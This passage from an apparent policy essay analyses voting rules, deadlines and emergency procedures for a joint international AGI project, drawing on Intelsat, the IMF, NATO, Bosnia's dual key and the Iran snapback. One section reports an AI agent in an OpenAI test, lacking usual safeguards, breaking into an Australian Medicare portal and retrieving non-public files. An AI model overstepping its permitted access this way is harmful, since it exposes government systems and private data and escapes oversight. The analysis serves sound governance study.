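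| Who buys the 23%? | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| Countries | No | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

These figures assume the treaty requires two thirds of the votes members can cast, not two thirds of all equity. The wording, "supermajority (⅔) vote share", fits that reading best. MacAskill probably didn't intend the result, since the main text gives the United States 52% of the votes.

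In the third case, the United States is only just above two thirds, and it would drop below that if countries bought a little more than one of the 23 points. In the fourth case, they would have to buy more than 11 points to bring it below that threshold. The fourth case may be more realistic, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, and very few of the countries that share the 10% would qualify.

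The project would also start in one of the last two rows, regardless of who bought the shares later, because investors would buy the 23% in stages and nobody could vote with unsold shares. On the first day, the United States could choose the company that builds AGI and set the limits on the model's constitution without any partner's support. Those are two of the earliest major decisions and perhaps the two most important.

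Even if countries eventually bought everything, the draft treaty would give the other eight founders little protection. The United States would need 14.7 more points to win a vote, and it could get them from non-founders, who would hold 33, even if all eight founders voted no.

The 1964 Intelsat formula would avoid most of this. If the required majority is the largest member's vote share plus a fixed margin, that member can never pass a decision alone, however its share changes. With a margin of 12.5 points, the United States would need outside support in every row of the table. That support could still come from non-founders, so the formula doesn't replace a test by headcount.

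The founders should also agree on who determines whether a decision is major. In Intelsat after 1973, the chairman ruled on whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two thirds of the governors present, each with one vote, could overturn the ruling. MacAskill's draft has no equivalent. If the board settled such disputes by an ordinary vote, the United States could decide for itself when it needed its partners' consent.

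### Six founders out of nine

Under the rule in MacAskill's main text, major decisions need the support of two thirds of the nine founders, which is six. The United States would therefore need five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block it. This is the only rule that restrains the United States on major decisions if companies hold the 23% or nobody has bought it yet. If countries hold all of it, the vote test also restrains the United States, because with five average partners it would have about 61% of the votes and would still need about five more percentage points.

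The partners will want to know how often a rule like this would let the project act. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of a body's power to act: the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. It runs from 0 for a body that can never pass a proposal to 1 for one that approves everything.

Nine founders can vote yes or no in 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Suppose the United States must agree, since it holds more than a third of the votes, and that its agreement is enough to meet the vote test. A proposal then passes if at least five of the other eight say yes. There are 56 ways to choose five of them, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and one to choose all eight, for a total of 93. The power to act is 93/512, or 18%. Under unanimity it is 1/512, or 0.2%.

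Coleman's measure assumes that each member independently has a 50% chance of voting yes, so it is better for comparing rules than for predicting votes. Governments that have joined a project together would agree more often than that. If the United States is in favour and each partner independently has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, the proposal passes 94% of the time under the six-of-nine rule and 17% of the time under unanimity. If most partners dislike the proposal and each has only a 30% chance of supporting it, with the United States still in favour, it passes 6% of the time under the six-of-nine rule.

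| Founders who must agree | Partners who can block | Coleman's measure, if the US must agree | Popular proposal passes (80% support) | Unpopular proposal passes (30% support) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 32% | 99% | 19% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 18% | 94% | 6% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 7% | 80% | 1% |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 0.2% | 17% | Less than 0.01% |

The last two columns allow a rough version of Buchanan and Tullock's calculation. Suppose that the project faces equal numbers of popular and unpopular proposals, and that the popular ones are the good ones. If approving a bad proposal is as harmful to the partners as rejecting a good one, the best rule is six of nine, which approves about 6% of bad proposals and rejects about 6% of good ones. If approving a bad one is ten times as harmful, the best rule is seven of nine, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, eight of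 nine. Unanimity is best only when approving a bad proposal is more than about 270 times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out the time members spend negotiating. But it suggests that major decisions shouldn't all have the same threshold, as MacAskill proposes. Six of nine seems reasonable for hiring a company, since the members can replace it. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model can't be undone, and waiting a few months does comparatively little harm, so a requirement of eight founders would be easy to defend.

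### Blocs and pressure

These figures also assume that governments decide independently, which they won't. MacAskill's founders are the five countries that already share intelligence, including the United States, and the four that supply the chip industry. Under the six-of-nine rule, the intelligence partners are one vote short of approving a major decision, and the chip countries have exactly enough votes to block one.

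If the four intelligence partners always support the United States, it needs only one of the four chip countries to pass the unpopular proposal from the table. If each chip country still has a 30% chance of agreeing, the proposal passes 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 6% when all eight partners decide independently.

The chip countries could respond by agreeing to vote together. As a bloc of four they would have a veto, which no single partner has. This would make the project somewhat slower to approve proposals that most members want. If the bloc had an 80% chance of supporting a popular proposal, and the other four partners decided separately, the proposal would pass about 80% of the time instead of 94%. That is the same rate as under a seven-of-nine rule with independent voting.

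The bloc would be fragile, because the United States would only need to win over one member. It could offer a data centre, a trade concession or early access to a model, or threaten to take something away. A country that depends on American troops for its defence would find it hard to be the fourth vote against. Officials were relying on the same thing in 1968 when they wrote that Washington could always find a few friends. Britain or Canada would not necessarily vote with Washington every time, particularly after their users lost access to American models in June 2026, but partners judging a draft should count the votes on the assumption that they might.

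A higher threshold makes it harder to pass a proposal by pressuring members. If seven of nine votes were required, the United States and its four intelligence partners would need two of the chip countries, and the unpopular proposal would pass 35% of the time. If eight were required, they would need three, and it would pass 8% of the time.

Another option is to require separate approval from each group. In the Seabed Authority's council, some decisions need a majority in each of several chambers of states with similar interests. If major decisions in an AI project needed approval from three of the four chip countries, the United States could not get around them by collecting votes elsewhere. The rule would give more power to countries that already have some, since they could refuse to supply the machines the project depends on, but it would not help countries without that leverage, such as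 New Zealand.

Small members may not even get a seat on the governing body. Intelsat's interim committee had seats only for members with at least 1.5% of the quotas, and smaller ones had to form groups to share a representative. At the IMF, small members band together to elect a director who casts all their votes. MacAskill's board would seat countries with more than 1% of the investment, but his plan doesn't specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. An equal split would give each about 1.9% and a seat. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get a fraction of 1%, so its consent as a founder could count towards the six even though it had no seat on the board. The treaty should give every founder a seat regardless of its investment.

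Small members often also ask for an exit clause. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found such clauses more often where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they need unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak states against later policy changes. An Intelsat member could leave on three months' notice, after settling its debts and its share of existing contracts. In a joint AI project, however, a government that quit after losing a vote would leave the model and most of the chips behind. Its threat to quit would influence the remaining members only if they would lose something too, such as a supply of chip-making machines or part of the key to the model's weights.

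## How long consent takes and what delay costs

Members need to know how long a decision will take, as well as who can block it. The time between an event and a joint response has five parts: somebody notices the event, tells the members, convenes them, gets a decision from them, and carries it out. A veto mostly affects the fourth part, which is often not the slowest. After an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, it took 83 days for someone to notice the breach and tell the government, and nine more for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

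### The Medicare breach

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency. Then, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

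Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for a day and a half. Staff then spent four days, including a weekend, confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

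| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia opens the email | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The government had also missed the breach, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the official investigation would ask why government systems had not detected it. Without the delay, the operators of three other health-related government websites that the agent's activity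 may have affected could have started checking months earlier.

If nine governments had then needed two weeks to meet and vote on a response, the whole process would have taken 106 days. Abolishing the vote would have saved 14 days, while halving the time OpenAI took to notice and report the breach would have saved more than 41.

The Medicare case involved one government and one company, so it doesn't show how long a joint decision would take. But a joint project would have the same weakness at the start, because most of the people who could notice a problem would work for a developer on the dominant member's territory, and the other members' time to respond would begin only when somebody told them. A deadline for reporting incidents, with a named official in each capital to receive the report, could therefore save more time than a lower voting threshold.

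### Waiting for the slowest government

Governments need time to consent even to proposals they support. A delegate has to send the question to their capital, ministries have to consult one another, and a senior official has to sign the answer.

A simple model shows how the voting rule affects this wait. Take the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, and assume that the United States is ready at once and that all eight partners will say yes. Each partner takes five days on average to instruct its delegate, and is as likely to answer on one day as on the next. With eight governments still to answer, the first reply arrives after 5/8 of a day on average. The next takes another 5/7 of a day, and so on. If six of the nine founders must agree, the project needs five partners:

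5/8 + 5/7 + 5/6 + 5/5 + 5/4 ≈ 4.4 days.

Unanimity requires waiting for the last three replies, which take a further 5/3, 5/2 and 5 days and bring the total to 13.6 days. That is about three times as long as the wait without them, even if nobody objects. The five-day average reply time is invented, but the ratio would be the same for any other average.

Political scientists have studied the same question in the European Union, where some laws need every government's consent and others only a qualified majority. Jonathan Golub examined directives in *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999), and Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000) examined about 5,000 proposals that the European Commission made between 1984 and 1995. Both studies used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that governments will adopt a pending proposal at each point in time and includes proposals still pending when the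 study ends. Both found that governments decided faster when a qualified majority was enough, and that giving the European Parliament a larger role slowed decisions. Requiring a second body's consent can therefore offset some of the time saved by a lower voting threshold.

Later studies qualified the earlier findings but did not overturn them. Golub argued in 2007 that earlier models had wrongly assumed that a voting rule has the same effect on a new proposal as on one pending for years. Robin Hertz and Dirk Leuffen (2011) found that the EU legislated more slowly as it gained members. None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of the subject, because governments kept unanimity for matters such as tax, on which they disagree most. The studies also covered legislation, which usually takes many months, rather than emergency decisions.

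EU sanctions on Russia are a cleaner comparison because they always require unanimity. The EU adopted a package the day after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That May, the Commission proposed a package that included an embargo on Russian oil. Hungary held out for exemptions, and the EU adopted the package 30 days after the proposal. The unanimity rule caused little delay when member states agreed, but it gave Hungary bargaining power when they did not.

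### Five years for the IMF

The International Monetary Fund had a longer wait after its members had voted. On 15 December 2010, its board of governors approved a reform that would double members' quotas, the contributions that mainly determine their votes. The reform would also shift more than six percentage points of quota share to large emerging economies and other under-represented countries. Members hoped it would take effect by October 2012.

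The reform included an amendment to the IMF's founding agreement, so it needed acceptance by three fifths of the members and by members holding 85% of the votes. The United States held almost 17% of the votes, so it could block the reform alone. The American government supported the reform, but American law required Congress to approve it, and Congress did not do so until 18 December 2015. By then more than 140 of the 188 members had accepted it. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, over five years after the governors' vote and 39 days after Congress acted.

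In practice, therefore, Congress held the American veto, although it had no seat at the IMF. The other members could not outvote Congress, and they had little to offer it because the US administration already agreed with them. The delay also hurt the United States. China and its partners founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while the reform was stuck, and some economists linked the bank's founding to the delay.

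Founders of a joint AI project should check which decisions need approval from a national legislature. A treaty amendment probably does, and a request for more money might. If the treaty sets the members' limit on training runs, one legislature could keep an outdated limit in force for years. The founders could instead put the limit in a technical annex that the board can change by supermajority.

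### The two keys in Bosnia

The best-known case of a double veto over urgent decisions is from the war in Bosnia. Between 1993 and 1995, NATO aircraft could attack ground targets only if both NATO and the United Nations agreed. Officials called this the "dual key".

NATO and the UN each had a reason to want a veto over air strikes. NATO had the aircraft, and Bosnian Serb forces could retaliate against the thousands of lightly armed UN peacekeepers spread across Bosnia. In 1993, the Security Council declared six besieged towns "safe areas" and authorised states to support the peacekeepers from the air, in close coordination with the UN secretary-general. That August, NATO's governments agreed that the secretary-general would have to authorise the first air strike.

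The UN's key covered two kinds of attack. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali kept formal authority over air strikes, the wider attacks meant to punish or deter. In early 1994 he allowed Yasushi Akashi, his civilian representative in the former Yugoslavia, to approve close air support, meaning attacks on forces that were threatening UN troops. The admiral commanding NATO's forces in southern Europe, first Jeremy Boorda and then Leighton Smith, held NATO's key, within limits set by the member governments.

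UN peacekeepers in Bosnia first asked for close air support on 12 March 1994. Approval took so long that no aircraft attacked. A month later, NATO bombed a Serb command post near the safe area of Goražde, and Serb forces took about 150 peacekeepers hostage and shot down a British jet. They seized hundreds more peacekeepers after air strikes in May 1995. General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, thought the Serbs took hostages both in response to air strikes and to prevent more of them, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

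That was the position when Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. The United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999) reconstructs the attack mainly from reports that the Dutch peacekeepers and UN military observers filed at the time. The Dutch battalion asked for air support several times. UN officers higher in the chain of command turned down the early requests, so Akashi never had to decide on them. On 9 July the UN warned the Serbs that it would call in aircraft if they attacked a line of Dutch soldiers south of the town. The Serbs attacked the next evening. General Bernard Janvier, who commanded all UN forces in the region, consulted his staff for hours and then put off the decision, because the fighting had died down and it was dark.

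The Dutch battalion expected air strikes early on 11 July, but headquarters was waiting for a new request. NATO aircraft that had been in the air since dawn had to return to Italy to refuel. Akashi approved close air support shortly after noon, and the first bombs fell at about 2.40 p.m., when the town was already falling. The Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, the Dutch defence minister asked for the attacks to stop, and the UN called them off. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

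The two organisations still required both keys but gave them to people closer to the fighting. On 26 July, Boutros-Ghali delegated authority over air strikes to Janvier. Akashi gave Janvier authority over close air support, which Janvier could delegate to Rupert Smith. NATO's governments also gave their commanders more freedom, and the allies threatened a much heavier response to any further attack on a safe area. On 28 August, a mortar shell killed about 40 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so Rupert Smith held the UN's key, and he and Admiral Smith agreed on air strikes that day. They waited until the last British troops had left Goražde through Serb territory. The bombing began early on 30 August, less than two days after the shell fell, and hit 338 targets in three weeks.

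Former officials who discussed these events at a conference agreed that the dual key was cumbersome and "hampered an effective response" (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). But they also had other explanations. Rupert Smith blamed the failure to connect the use of force to a political aim. Joris Voorhoeve, the former Dutch defence minister, thought air power could have deterred the Serbs if the UN and NATO had threatened it consistently.

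The case is weaker evidence against vetoes than it first appears. In the week that Srebrenica fell, NATO was ready and most of the delay arose within the UN, so a single UN key held by the same officers could have been just as slow. By the end of August, commanders in the field held the keys, but the most exposed troops had also left and the main governments had decided to use force. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Removing the UN's veto in July might not have helped, since NATO's members included the countries whose soldiers were at risk.

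Exposure to retaliation would also affect a joint AI project. Suppose each founder holds a kill switch that works in seconds, and one of them sees signs of a takeover by the dominant member. If that founder's hospitals and banks run on the project's models, or its defence depends on American troops, it may hesitate for days before using the switch. Quicker procedures would not solve that problem, but founders could prepare by keeping substitutes for the services they might have to turn off.

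### What 60 days is worth

In 1964, Intelsat's committee had to wait 60 days before a lower voting threshold applied to some decisions. A satellite programme that took years could tolerate that delay. In AI, how much a delay matters depends on how quickly the technology is improving, which two recent studies tried to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence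 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

On the central estimate, a 60-day wait now loses as much progress as a 120-day wait did before. METR allowed for a range of 78 to 180 days around the 120-day figure. Anthropic's redactions make these figures hard to check, and the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

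*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower skill, choosing experiments, on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that programming skill would not affect the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The baseline was the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. A model that matched the baseline score with half the computing time counted as twice as efficient.

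The best of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the new rate, 60 days are worth a factor of

2^(60/91) ≈ 1.6.

The study's confidence interval for the doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, gives a factor between 1.3 and 2.2 for 60 days. But the same models show no acceleration when compared by their final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At that rate, the factor for 60 days is only 1.1.

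| Wait | Days | Growth if efficiency doubles every 3 months | Growth if final scores double every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from five of eight partners | 4.4 | 3% | 1% |
| Replies from all eight partners | 13.6 | 11% | 2% |
| Intelsat's waiting period | 60 | 58% | 10% |
| From the Medicare breach to the prime minister's office | 92 | 101% | 15% |

(At the faster rate, the IMF's delay would cover 20 doublings, or more than a millionfold increase. Nobody should extrapolate a trend from one year that far.)

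These percentages measure how much the best models improve during the wait, but the project's own loss depends on what members block. Its researchers can keep working if only a model's release is delayed, whereas stopping a training run puts the project behind any rival that keeps going. The figures also matter to members waiting for information, because a three-month-old safety report may describe a model that is half as efficient at research as the one now in use.

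### Delay as a cost and as a purpose

In their bridge-powers memo, Abecassis and colleagues worry mainly about falling behind. They want "accountability without paralysis", with member states overseeing appointed managers who can act without asking them each time. They think even successful precedents such as CERN and Intelsat would need major changes to move fast enough for AI. This concern makes sense for their project in particular, because a partnership without the United States or China would start behind both and have no lead to lose while its members deliberated.

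The voting rule affects how quickly votes could use up a project's lead. Suppose a project is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, stops work for each of four votes on every new AI model, and waits as long for replies as in the voting model above. The votes take about 18 days per AI model if six of nine founders must approve, and 54 if all nine must. Under unanimity, the project would lose its lead while developing its second AI model. This is close to a worst case, since governments could prepare for votes they knew were coming and some work could continue. Still, the possible delay helps explain why a dominant member with a rival close behind might refuse unanimity even if it trusted its partners.

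Delay is most dangerous when harm is already spreading. If someone has stolen the weights, or an agent is attacking other countries' computers, each hour of discussion gives the thief or the agent more time. In such a case, the dominant member also has its best excuse to act alone, because it can say it had no time to ask. Its partners would find that claim hard to dispute if it had learned of the problem weeks before they did.

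The argument for delay is that the technology is dangerous. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill lists the ability to slow down, even by pausing for a few months at a time, as one of the main benefits of a joint project. By pooling resources, the members could get further ahead of their competitors and then use part of the lead to test models and fix problems. Partly for this reason, he suggests training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and he would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. He also considers bureaucracy a danger, because a slow project could fall behind or make incompetent decisions about safety.

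Some developers want more time too. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL reported. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. A joint project could make its members slow down together, although competition from outside the project would still limit how long they could wait.

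Researchers can use a planned pause to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, but while a project waits for a government with a veto to reply, they may have nothing new to test. A rival still gains a day for each day of delay. A veto therefore improves safety only if the members use the time to learn something that could change their decision, or if the blocked action would have been a mistake.

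Much therefore depends on the default outcome if members reach no decision by the deadline. Releasing model weights can wait, so the safe default is not to release them. But if an agent is breaking into hospital computer systems, taking no action by default would leave it running while nine governments arranged a meeting.

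## Writing rules for emergencies and deadlocks

A veto helps the member that prefers what happens when no decision is reached. Suppose members can't agree whether a training run should continue. If the treaty lets the run continue until they vote to stop it, deadlock favors whoever wants the run. If permission expires every month unless they vote to renew it, deadlock favors whoever wants the run to end. Rules built into AI chips could expire in the same way. The vote shares and required majority are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether members vote to stop the run or to renew it.

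The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, and until December 2025 all 27 governments had to renew the freeze every six months, according to SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy studies. Hungary or Slovakia could therefore have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it. On 12 December 2025, the Council of the EU moved the freeze to Article 122 of the EU treaty, which requires only a qualified majority. *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine* (The Kyiv Independent, 2025) reported that about €210 billion will now stay frozen by default until a qualified majority votes to release it. Hungary can still vote against the freeze but can no longer end it alone.

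Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure was really foreign policy and that the EU exceeded its powers. Outvoted members can raise this kind of objection whenever the others change a default during a dispute. Founders of a joint project should therefore set the defaults in the original treaty, which each of them must accept.

Defaults can also get worse over time. A fixed compute limit becomes looser as methods improve, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After two years of deadlock over a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a run just under it would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, which favours whoever wants bigger runs. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf thought that unanimity tends to produce poor policies of this kind. His paper *The Joint-Decision Trap* compares German federalism with the European Community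 and concludes that joint decisions turn out badly unless governments treat them as shared problems and stop bargaining.

### Majorities that fall with time

Some rules lower the required majority after a waiting period, as Intelsat's did after 60 days. Suppose permission to use a new model for AI research needs eight of nine founders for the first two weeks and six after that. A proposal with six supporters will pass on day 15 if they wait, so they have little reason to offer the other three founders anything. The waiting period helps the opponents only if they use it to change a supporter's mind.

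A member close to the lower threshold can abuse this rule. In MacAskill's plan, that member would usually be the United States. It could file a proposal months early, so that the required majority had already fallen by the time the model was ready and its partners learned what the model could do. To prevent this, the waiting period should start when members receive the safety case and restart if the proposal changes.

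### Pauses that lapse

Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff and project leaders order an emergency pause and require a safety case before work resumed. A joint project could safely give any founding member the same power, provided that the pause expired unless other members confirmed it.

The length of a pause matters because governments that support it may still reply too late to save it. In the earlier model, each partner needs five days on average to instruct its delegate. In this example, one partner orders a pause, the United States objects, and the other seven would all support the pause if they answered in time.

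| Length of pause | Chance that three of the seven confirm in time | Chance that five of the seven confirm in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 69% | 15% |
| 5 days | 93% | 49% |
| 7 days | 99% | 76% |

The pause would need the support of four founders if three confirmations were required, and six if five were required. Four founders seems the better requirement. Under a six-of-nine rule, any four could have blocked the run before it started, so it makes sense that four can keep it stopped for a while.

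A founder that wants concessions could still order one pause after another. A limit of one unconfirmed seven-day pause per quarter would cap the delay at about 8% of the project's time. The dominant member could also abuse the rule by letting the time run out. If its staff hold the test results and release them on the sixth day, the others have one day to study them. The agreement could stop the clock until members have the evidence, but then a neutral party would have to decide when they have it.

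### A technical head with emergency powers

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, makes that kind of judgement. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute limits on training runs, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. Each change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto that approval.

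Suppose researchers find a method that makes small runs dangerous, and on 1 March the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. China approves and the United States does not. The lower limit expires at the end of 30 March and the old one returns.

It is less clear whether the United States could cancel the change on 1 March. A general clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and Scher and colleagues comment that its rapid decisions are subject to that veto. On this reading, slow governments could not hold up a change during the 30 days, but a Council member that opposed it could cancel it. However, the emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after day 30, so a Director-General could argue that nobody can cancel a change before then. The drafters should settle this point, since the clause exists for cases in which one power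 may disagree. They should also decide whether the Director-General may reissue an expired change. The clause does not forbid this, and a chain of 30-day orders could last for years.

The technical body has a separate power to pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. This pause has no 30-day limit and lasts until the body considers it safe to resume the run. But the general veto seems to cover pauses too, which would let the United States veto a pause on an American run.

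Whoever controls the Director-General's appointment can abuse the emergency powers. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall them. Both powers have to agree on the appointment, so neither can install a loyalist, but a Director-General who wants a second term has to keep both content. If they can't agree on anyone, the post could fall vacant and nobody could use the emergency powers. It would be safer for a deputy to serve until the two powers agree.

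A bigger gap in MacAskill's plan is that the United States could choose the project's head alone, because that appointment is not on the list of major decisions and so would need only a simple majority. A joint project that delegates emergency powers should require at least six founders to agree on who holds them.

### Consent by silence

NATO takes no formal votes. When delegates can't speak for their capitals at a meeting, the secretary general or a committee chair may circulate a text with a deadline. The text stands unless an ally objects in writing before then, and an objection normally sends it back to committee. Leo Michel, who describes the procedure in a memo for FOI (2024), the Swedish Defence Research Agency, thinks the difference between acquiescing and voting yes matters enormously in practice. In 1999, polls showed that 95% of Greeks opposed NATO's intervention in Kosovo. The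 Greek government took no part in the combat missions and did not object to the air campaign, but it would have found it much harder to vote for the war.

The silence procedure works less well when several governments object. In February 2003, the United States asked NATO to plan Turkey's defence ahead of the invasion of Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004), France, Germany and Belgium broke the silence and blocked the request. The United States then helped move the question to a committee on which France had no seat. Germany dropped its objection, Belgium did the same once it was alone, and the committee approved the plan.

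A dominant member could copy either part of that manoeuvre, by taking a contested question to a friendlier committee or by winning over its partners one at a time until the last opponent had to object alone. The chair could also abuse the procedure by setting a short deadline. The Australian agency that received OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took a day and a half to open it, so a text with a 24-hour deadline would have passed before the agency read it. A joint project that treated silence as consent would need proof that each capital had received the text, and a ban on changing committees after an objection.

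Some UN sanctions committees have gone further. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes an occasional practice called "negative consensus", under which a decision stands unless every member rejects it, so one supporter is enough to pass anything. That might suit a short pause, but it would be a very bad rule for releasing model weights.

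### Acting first and asking later

A member that acts at once and seeks approval afterwards loses no time. The member that has the computers is best placed to do this. If the United States deployed a new model in its army on Monday and asked for approval on Friday, partners that objected would have to demand that it withdraw a system its soldiers had started to rely on.

This device is safest when governments have agreed in advance what kind of act they might approve. During the Kosovo war, NATO's members divided targets into three phases, from air defences to police headquarters in cities. They had to approve the move to each new phase, but not individual targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Britain raised the most obstacles to the later phases, although press reports had blamed France. FOI also mentions the possibility of letting NATO's top commander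 move forces or raise their readiness, while governments still decide whether to use them.

A joint project could similarly let the host prepare a deployment but not start it. If the host may start one before approval, the treaty should permit only acts the host can reverse, and should require the host to reverse them if approval hasn't come by a fixed date. Without that requirement, the host would gain from every delay in the vote.

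### The Iran deal's snapback

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The other parties to the deal were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. If Iran broke the limits, the Council could in principle vote for new sanctions, but Russia or China could veto them. The drafters of Resolution 2231 avoided this with a procedure called snapback:

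1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Diplomats called the snapback of sanctions on Iran "reversing the power of the veto", according to Sievers and Daws. Russia could ordinarily veto a resolution that punished Iran, but under snapback, sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. That resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, so sanctions would return if one permanent member voted no or any seven members withheld their support.

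The snapback procedure left open who could trigger it. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback two years later. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. European governments disagreed, and the sanctions remained lifted.

Meanwhile, international inspectors found that Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and held nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. China blamed the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to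 Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed six more months of relief, which the Council rejected by the same margin on 26 September. The sanctions returned the next day.

Russia, China and Iran deny that the UN sanctions on Iran returned. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out the dispute. Russia argued that the three European governments had broken the nuclear deal themselves, and that the parties had never agreed to start the dispute procedure that had to come first. The Europeans replied that they had started it in January 2020, and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this. At the September vote, Britain's representative argued that the resolution required only a notification. Russia, China and Iran also hold that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, as scheduled.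 The Europeans had left themselves little time, because the 30 days after notification had to run out before that date, and a notification after 18 September would have been too late.

Snapback removed the veto over restoring the sanctions on Iran but not over enforcing them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 Council members voted in favour. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The sanctions committee had no chair and could not work because Council members had not agreed on who should lead the Council's committees. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member.

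Founders who copy snapback should therefore also have the chair, the experts and their budget continue by default. They should name the body that decides whether a complaint is valid, and specify whether a former member can still make one.

Snapback also protects the accuser's veto, which matters a great deal in a project with one dominant member. Suppose a member loses access to the joint model 30 days after a complaint unless two thirds of the votes are cast to keep it. If the partners complain about the United States, its 52% of the votes isn't enough to keep its access. But if the United States complains about the Netherlands, it can cut off Dutch access by withholding its votes, whatever the other members think. Replacing the weighted vote with a requirement that six founders support continued access would solve this. Any four founders could then enforce a complaint, but none could do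 so alone.

### An alarm, hour by hour

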